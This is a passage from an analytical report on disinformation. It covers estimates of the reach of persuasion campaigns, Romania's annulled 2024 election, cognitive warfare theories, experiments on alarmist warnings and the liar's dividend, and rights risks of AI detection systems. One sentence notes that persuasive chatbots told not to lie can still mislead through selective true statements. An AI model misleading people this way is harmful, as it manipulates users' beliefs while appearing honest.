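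2. Outside the experiment, 4% of the public see the video. The average shift is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. That is 20,000 new believers among 400,000 viewers.
3. Half of the change fades within a month, which leaves 0.1 points, or 10,000 people.

A national poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so it would not detect either figure. The true effect may be even smaller. If three quarters of the viewers already believed in the plot, the video could have persuaded only the other 100,000. In the experiment, it persuaded 5 of every 80 people who didn't already believe. At that rate, it would persuade 6,250 viewers, or 0.06% of the public.

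Suppose the service now releases an equally effective video every month. The first adds 0.2 points. A month later, 0.1 points remain and the second video adds another 0.2. Through repetition alone, the total approaches 0.4 points, double the effect of one video, but never passes it, because the amount that fades each month grows until it cancels the gain from the new video.

If a quarter of each video's effect never fades, however, 0.05 points remain from every month. That adds up to 0.6 points after a year and about six after ten years, which would be enough to decide many elections. Whether effects accumulate thus depends on how much of them persists long after most experiments have ended. Budak and colleagues cite research showing that effects on attitudes and beliefs fade quickly, whereas Hackenburg's team found that about 40% of the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot remained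 after a month. Neither finding shows how much remains after five years.

Suppose the most committed viewers, 0.5% of the public or 50,000 people, follow the service's channels every day, and a year of this raises the share of them who are prepared to threaten election officials from 1% to 3%. The campaign has then produced 1,000 more such people. The national share has risen by only 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for a survey to detect. But if the country has 500 election offices, there are now an average of two more people per office who are prepared to threaten its staff.

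The sceptics' evidence shows that a small group of people accounts for most exposure to disinformation. Budak and colleagues therefore urge platforms and researchers to measure what happens among these people, in the "tails" of the distribution.

### Searches, rumours and violence

*Conspiracy to Commit* (Aziani, Lo Giudice and Shadman Yazdi, 2025) tests whether Google searches for conspiracy theories help to predict hate crimes. It uses weekly search figures for 36 theories and related terms in Michigan from 2015 to 2019, 262 weeks in which the state recorded about 7.7 hate crimes a week. The researchers trained a neural network to predict hate crimes from past hate crimes and the time of year, then trained it again with the searches for one theory added and checked whether its errors shrank. They repeated this with the searches shifted by up to three weeks to detect delayed effects, and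 with the searches shifted in the other direction in case the crimes were driving the searches.

Searches for 28 of the 36 terms never helped, while searches for the other eight reduced the error by 0.33% to 6.42%. The largest improvement came from searches for the "great replacement", at a delay of three weeks. Searches about the Rothschild family, a frequent target of antisemitic theories, helped at four of the five timings. Aziani and colleagues say the relationship may not be causal, since a tense political climate could increase both the searches and the crimes.

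The improvement is small in practical terms. Without search data, the network's predictions were off by roughly 2.4 hate crimes a week, and adding the great replacement searches reduced that error to about 2.3. The week with the most hate crimes had 20.

The results may also be due to chance. The team ran 180 comparisons, five for each term, and adding the searches reduced the prediction error in 15 of them. A useless extra input will sometimes improve a prediction by chance, especially when the test covers only about a year of data, as it does here. When the researchers shuffled the searches behind the promising results into a random order, most of the results got worse, as they should if the timing mattered. But those results had been picked because they were good, so some worsening was likely in any case. The pattern across terms also counts against a causal reading. Searches for "white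 genocide" and the "Kalergi Plan", which make almost the same claim as the great replacement, didn't improve the predictions, while searches for the Tuskegee syphilis study, a real abuse in which American health officials left Black men untreated for decades, did. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but it supports a weak link at most.

Direct cases are more convincing than statistics of this kind. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups in India, and mobs killed 29 innocent people in at least 16 attacks, according to BuzzFeed News. The attackers believed they had caught the kidnappers, so hardly anyone doubts that the rumours helped cause the deaths. Parents already feared for their children, so persuading them took no skill, and no evidence suggests that an organised campaign started the rumours.

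The Indian case also points to a gap in the sceptics' evidence, which comes mostly from the United States and western Europe. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this and expect people elsewhere to see more false and extreme material. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing such material went to countries other than the United States. The company offered its service in 110 languages but had reviewers for only 70.

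### Romania's annulled election

The most drastic official response to a suspected campaign came in Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his publicity had come from TikTok. Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence files describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid influencers $381,000 in a month. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

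The accounts and payments are evidence of the campaign's output, and TikTok's view counts are evidence of its reach. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many Romanians voted for Georgescu because of it. The vote count shows how many such votes he would have needed to reach the run-off, which was limited to the top two candidates. Georgescu won about 2.12 million votes, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, came third with about 1.77 million. If the voters the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates, he needed about 350,000 of them, or one in six of his votes. If they would otherwise have split evenly between his two nearest rivals, about 235,000 would have been enough.

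Those figures equal 3.8% and 2.5% of all votes cast. The invented campaign above moved the public by 0.2 points, so a campaign in Romania would have needed a far greater reach, a far greater effect on each viewer, or both. This is conceivable. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact has no persuasive effect on average in American general elections. But they found that campaigns can persuade people in primaries, where all candidates belong to one party and voters can't simply follow a party label. Romania's first round, with a little-known independent in a crowded field, looks more like a primary.

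Two later developments complicated the case. Reporters at the Romanian site Snoop found that the National Liberal Party, Iohannis's own former party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said that others had diverted its campaign from its purpose. At least part of the effort that looked foreign therefore had domestic funding. Then the authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who presented himself as Georgescu's ally, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Sceptics can reasonably argue that demand for such a candidate already existed. But the annulment had angered many voters, so the repeat election doesn't show how the first would have gone without the campaign.

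To get better evidence, researchers would have needed to survey a panel of voters before and after the campaign began and link their answers to TikTok's record of what each of them had watched, much as Eady's team did with Twitter. They could then have compared similar people who saw different amounts of the material. Nobody had such a panel ready, and it might still have missed a difference of two or three points. The files the government released could not have answered the question, however accurate they were.

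The court reasoned that undeclared money and hidden use of digital tools had distorted voters' free choice and violated the equality between candidates. This is a judgement about conduct, which evidence of payments can support. The court didn't claim to know how many votes the campaign had moved. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and not on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

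### Who has to prove what?

Some of the dispute would continue even if everyone accepted the same facts and definitions, because the two sides disagree about what to assume when evidence is missing. Sceptics think that anyone who claims misinformation changes elections or drives violence must show more than a correlation. *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem* (2023) doubts that research has established such effects, and warns that efforts to target the problem can harm liberal democracy. Ecker and colleagues worry more that policymakers will hear "limited effects" and conclude that they can safely ignore the problem.

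Ecker and colleagues can fairly point out that evidence is missing partly because platforms hold the data and share less of it than they once did. Exposing thousands of people to dangerous falsehoods as an experiment would also be unethical. But the difficulty of measuring an effect doesn't show that it exists. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from persuasion to "epistemic disruption", in which organisers try to wear down shared standards of truth, an effect that is even harder to measure. Anyone who argues that such a shift is happening, or makes similar claims about cognitive warfare, needs to say which measurement would show that a campaign had failed.

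The sceptics sometimes treat "no detectable effect" as "no effect". Eady's study could not have detected the few tenths of a percentage point that decided the 2016 election, and Budak and colleagues admit that the total effect of social media on society is probably unknowable. The sceptics' standard of evidence would also make it hard to show that television, advertising or schoolbooks have much effect.

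The amount of proof needed should depend on the decision. A platform removing fifty accounts that pose as townspeople needs evidence of deceit but no estimate of votes moved, because the deceit breaks its rules whether or not it worked. A health ministry deciding where to spend its budget needs a rough comparison, and Allen's study suggests that it should worry more about careless headlines than about fringe websites. A government that wants to restrict legal speech, or a court asked to cancel nine million votes, should need much stronger evidence. Any claim that a campaign changed the result should include an estimate of how many votes it moved.

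## Do warnings about cognitive warfare themselves feed suspicion?

Warnings about disinformation can have effects even when the disinformation has none. In May 2023 NATO published a YouTube video telling viewers "Your mind is under constant attack" over unsettling images of Russian subversion. Henning Lahmann, a legal scholar at Leiden University, calls the video "slightly unhinged" in Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024). People who often hear such warnings may start to doubt accurate news as well as false news.

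### A familiar plot

In the video's story, a secret enemy attacks a public that can't feel the attack and doesn't know it is a target, and only a few experts understand what is going on. QAnon tells a similar story. Some warnings also come close to Barkun's principle that nothing happens by accident. When Parisians panicked about bedbugs in 2023, some people blamed Russia. Lahmann thinks Russian operatives probably didn't start the rumour and only exploited it once it was spreading, and he asks when it became cognitive warfare.

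Aaron Rodriguez Sandoval, a speaker at the JCRT conference, argues that the concept of cognitive warfare depends on inherited religious ideas, in which perception has become corrupt and must be purified before a final victory. Even if he is right about its origins, that doesn't show that the concept is mistaken.

In politics, warnings about cognitive warfare can give each side a reason to treat the other's opinions as the work of an enemy. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) ask why anyone should accept losing an election if they think manipulated voters decided it. A government that constantly tells citizens how easily they are deceived may also help a hostile state whose main aim is to make them distrust their press and elections.

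The main reply is that some of these enemies exist. In this report's neutral sense, the claim that Russian operatives secretly coordinate false stories is a conspiracy theory, and it is true. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, has documented the Russian network Storm-1516. The European Policy Centre's *Storm-1516* reports that the network carried out 77 operations between August 2023 and the spring of 2025. Anyone who thinks VIGINUM has blamed the wrong people can examine the accounts and websites it lists. However sinister an accusation sounds, it isn't self-sealing if investigators could withdraw it after finding a mistake.

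But the same commentary describes an operation designed to "hijack reality". The 77 operations are evidence of output, but they don't show that anyone's sense of reality has changed. Warnings often move like this from a documented campaign to an undocumented effect, and readers who accept the first claim may not notice that the second needs its own evidence.

Attribution can be weak too. EU Cyber Direct's *Cognitive resilience and the expanding risk perimeter* argues that cognitive operations leave observable traces. It cites an analysis by the private firm Alto Intelligence of networks of supposedly local news outlets that became active around the time Russian drones entered European airspace in autumn 2025. Honest outlets also publish quickly after a drone crosses the border, so timing alone can't identify a campaign. Shared ownership, payments or identical errors would be better evidence.

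### Could anyone disprove the exhaustion theory?

On 1 December 2026, Small Wars Journal published an essay that makes the problem harder. Pîrlogeanu (2026), in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, argues that researchers who look for changed beliefs are measuring the wrong thing, because cognitive warfare wears down people's ability to judge. His mechanism needs only a threat that is frequent, unpredictable and impossible to act on:

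1. The amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to threats, reacts before a person has understood the message. Electrodes in human brains have recorded responses to fearful faces after about 74 milliseconds.
2. Within minutes the body prepares to fight or run. A headline allows neither, so the tension continues.
3. Over the following hours, stress that people can't control weakens the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory. They read without remembering and struggle to decide.
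4. They reach for their phones again, and find more alarming material.

He also hypothesises that a population can cross a threshold, after which the damage to civic life continues even if the pressure stops.

His example is Plauru, a Romanian village across the Danube from the Ukrainian port of Izmail, which Russian drones attacked in the summer of 2023. On 4 September Ukraine said drones had fallen in Romania, and Romania denied it. Two days later, Romania's defence minister confirmed that searchers had found fragments near the village. The villagers could do nothing about the drones, and their government had given them a false account.

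Pîrlogeanu points out that the scientists he cites weren't studying information conflict, and considers their agreement strong corroboration. But their experiments support separate links in a chain. If four links each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have only a 41% chance. Some of the links also stretch the evidence, such as by applying findings about fearful faces to news headlines. He acknowledges that he inferred the order of the stages from studies of individuals, and that researchers haven't tested it on the populations he is writing about.

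Pîrlogeanu's use of negative results needs the most care. Eady's team found no measurable relationship between Russian posts and Americans' attitudes or votes, and Pîrlogeanu says this is what one should expect if the campaigns aim at exhaustion. One should also expect it if the campaigns did nothing, so the result can't favour either explanation. If he counted every failure to persuade as a sign of exhaustion, no such failure could count against his theory, but he promises a companion article with a measurement that "can be proven wrong".

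A fair test could compare Plauru with a similar village farther from the drones, and record sleep, memory, the time people need to reach a decision, and their willingness to vote. Several results would count against him:

- The people of Plauru might do no worse than the others.
- They might do worse, but equally so in weeks with and without alarming online messages. That would suggest that the war is exhausting them, and that an information campaign adds little.
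- They might recover soon after the attacks stop, which would count against the threshold.

Pîrlogeanu would also need to say in advance what exhaustion looks like. A critic in Small Wars Journal observes that overload doesn't produce a predictable failure, since an overloaded commander might freeze, hand the decision to a subordinate or escalate. If panic, apathy and calm all counted as symptoms, no behaviour could refute the theory. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* warns against treating confusion or hesitation during a campaign as evidence of a particular mental mechanism.

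The Second World War provides a partial test of Pîrlogeanu's theory. Before the war, British planners expected bombing to cause mass psychological breakdown, but it didn't. Pîrlogeanu could reply that Londoners had shelters and civil defence work, whereas his theory concerns threats that people can't act on. That reply is legitimate, and it implies that giving the people of Plauru shelters, drills and reliable alerts should protect their judgement even if the drones keep coming.

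### Experiments on alarm

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One group of 596 read a journalistic article that emphasised the dangers of disinformation. Another 590 read a balanced article that described the problem and the limits of its known effects. The remaining 604 read nothing.

Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the alarming article saw disinformation as a greater threat. They were more willing to support heavy restrictions on online speech and less satisfied with how American democracy was working. Their support for democracy as a system and their willingness to accept election results didn't change detectably. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat and had none of these side effects.

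Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the effects "rather small". But each came from one short article, and many participants were already so worried that their worry had little room to increase. An experiment with about 600 people in each group would usually miss an effect below about 0.11 of a standard deviation, so changes that small in support for democracy remain possible.

The alarming article created alarm using only true statements, through its choice of which to include, among them the study of fact-checked stories on Twitter that Pîrlogeanu also cites. Persuasive chatbots that are instructed not to lie can mislead people in the same way.

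In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues compared alarming, balanced and reassuring messages in a larger experiment with 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, the alarming message again raised the perceived threat and also increased polarisation compared with the other messages. But no message significantly changed satisfaction with democracy, so the experiment did not reproduce the most worrying American result. The balanced message made people more willing to challenge false claims, which suggests that a warning need not exaggerate to get people to act.

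Both experiments concern attitudes to disinformation and democracy, and neither had conspiracy mentality as a main outcome. So they show that alarm can make people see more manipulation around them, but not that it makes them more inclined to suspect plots in general.

Worry about disinformation also seems to be linked to a low opinion of other people. *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) reports two surveys of 300 people each in Britain, repeated with similar numbers of people in the United States. The best predictor of worry was the belief that other people, especially strangers rather than friends and family, are easier to fool than oneself. More worried people were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation. The surveys can't show whether a low opinion of others causes the worry or follows from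 it. Conspiracy believers who call everyone else "sheep" make a similar assumption about other people's gullibility.

### The liar's dividend

Warnings about fakes can also help liars, because once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend." In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her Detroit rally.

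Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published the main test in 2024. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. In some responses, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others, the politician accused opponents of spreading lies. Both kinds of response won back support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video, and they didn't reduce general trust in the media.

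The exception for video may not last. Schiff and her colleagues collected their data before anyone with a phone could make a realistic AI video, and "that video is fake" is a more plausible excuse now. Repeating the experiment with today's audiences would show how much more plausible it has become.

These experiments varied what the politician said, but not what the public had already heard about fakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot them, but made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. About one in six believed it and one in three were unsure, and the uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media. Together, these studies make it plausible that a general warning enlarges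 the liar's dividend, although none of them tested the whole sequence from the warning to the politician avoiding blame.

### AI that looks for enemies

The risk grows when a state acts on its warnings. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025), by three legal scholars at Leiden, examines proposals for AI systems that would detect hostile campaigns across the internet, alert officials, send out corrections or, as a last resort, remove posts and ban their authors. The research was funded through ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch project that has itself proposed an early warning system.

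They see three kinds of rights at risk. The first is privacy. To tell an enemy agent from an ordinary citizen, a system needs data on both, including people who have done nothing wrong. The second is communication. The European Convention on Human Rights protects false statements too, so a state can't ban a claim merely because it is untrue. A ban needs a basis in law and a specific aim, such as national security or public health. The third is self-determination, a people's right to govern itself. Citizens may choose to read foreign propaganda, and a government that decides which opinions are acceptable interferes with the process by which citizens are supposed to control it.

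Errors make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system checks ten million posts a day, of which 1,000 belong to a hostile campaign. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 950 hostile posts and 99,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged post in a hundred is hostile. Lahmann and colleagues add that officials tend to trust automated results, so even a system that only monitors could lead to unjustified action.

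A government also has to show that its measures are necessary, which is difficult when nobody can say how much harm a campaign does. Lahmann and colleagues consider the precautionary principle, a rule in European law that allows action against a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is. They would let a state rely on it to use AI against online speech only if a law allowed this and a competent authority had declared a public crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health. Otherwise, they think the duties that the EU's Digital Services Act already places on large platforms should be enough.

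The proposal's weakness is that it relies on the platforms. According to ECFR's *The battle for the mind*, large platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code by nearly a third between 2022 and 2025, and their fact-checking commitments by more than 60%. The code began as voluntary and the Act's legal duties remain, but TikTok strengthened its measures in Romania only after the court had annulled the election. A crisis rule also does little about slow campaigns, if those succeed at all.

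The EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU agency, makes the case for doing more. Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, define cognitive security as protecting people's perception and decision-making from outside manipulation. They want the EU to look beyond the enemy's tactics to the weaknesses that those tactics exploit, such as mental shortcuts and emotions that spread from person to person. They propose action at three levels:

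- **Strategic:** assess cognitive threats in every evaluation of hybrid threats, and set standards for resilience.
- **Operational:** create a civil and military scientific advisory group, and teach media literacy and awareness of cognitive biases.
- **Tactical:** train rapid response teams, which would also protect the personal data of soldiers, civilians and journalists.

Some of these recommendations do not conflict with Lahmann and colleagues. For example, protecting a journalist's home address restricts nobody's opinions. Catena and colleagues also recommend a test, developed in Sweden, for whether an activity deceives people about its source, intends harm, causes disproportionate disruption and amounts to covert interference. Investigators can check each of these, so the test could restrain exaggerated accusations.

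Catena and colleagues' call for "cognitive-vulnerability mapping" is more troubling, because somebody would have to record which groups are easy to manipulate. They don't discuss what this would mean for privacy or free expression. Citizens who learned that the state kept such a map would have good reason to be suspicious. Catena and colleagues say the need for action is clear but concede that the full cognitive impact of the new technologies remains "poorly understood". Such limited understanding can justify research and protective measures, but it is a poor basis for restricting speech.

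### Which responses lower suspicion?

Labels work best when they are specific. Saying that fact-checkers found a story false lowers belief in it, but Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Labels about origin can also mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 British and American adults, who rated those labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when they were true or a person had written them.

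Who labels a story as false also matters. Lahmann imagines a citizen who dislikes the government and gets an official phone alert saying that a story about a vaccine's dangers is false and part of a Russian campaign. The retired teacher in the town with the power cut, who already assumes that somebody arranged his flu jab, would probably take such an alert as evidence that he was right.

Exposing a network gives people evidence they can check, but it also publicizes the network. Catena and colleagues note that both the Doppelgänger campaign and the wide coverage of its exposure showed how far false copies of news sites could penetrate public debate. The balanced article in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment suggests a better way to report such cases. Investigators could publish evidence of who ran the accounts together with an estimate of how few real people responded, as OpenAI did in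 2024.

Teaching general scepticism has the clearest side effect. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and true statements. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much of what people read is false. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, five of them false, and believes 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If a lesson lowers those rates to 65% and 20%, they will believe on average 0.5 fewer false stories and almost five fewer true ones.

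Building trust in particular institutions should lower suspicion, but only if those institutions deserve it. Romania's government could have told the people of Plauru on 4 September that it didn't yet know whether drones had landed. That would have comforted them less than a denial, but it would still have been true two days later. An institution that campaigns for trust and then misleads people gives them a reason to believe the next rumour.

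Several JCRT speakers propose slower or more communal ways of judging claims. Adam Darlage wants more "interpretive friction", obstacles that make people consider rival explanations before settling on one. Gareth Evans-Jones of Bangor University recommends habits of listening from Jewish and Christian traditions, such as *havruta*, in which two people study a text together and challenge each other's readings. Vera Marchand of ESSEC Business School proposes lasting funding for local newspapers, schools, libraries and community forums, where people can check claims together.

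These are proposals, and their abstracts report no tests of whether the ideas make anyone less suspicious or harder to manipulate. Marchand mentions case studies of local efforts that eased information crises, but case studies can't show what would have happened without those efforts. Lisa Fazio's 2020 study gives some indirect support for delay. Americans who paused to explain why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false headlines, while their willingness to share true ones barely changed. But a pause of a few seconds before sharing is much less than Darlage has in mind.

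Shared discernment is riskier because QAnon followers also study texts together, and discussion among people who already agree can make them more certain. *Havruta* might help because the partner is supposed to object, a role close to Pyeong An Jang's "resistant other". Researchers could test this by asking people to judge a suspicious story alone, with a partner who shares their view, or with one who doesn't, and measuring their accuracy and certainty a month later.
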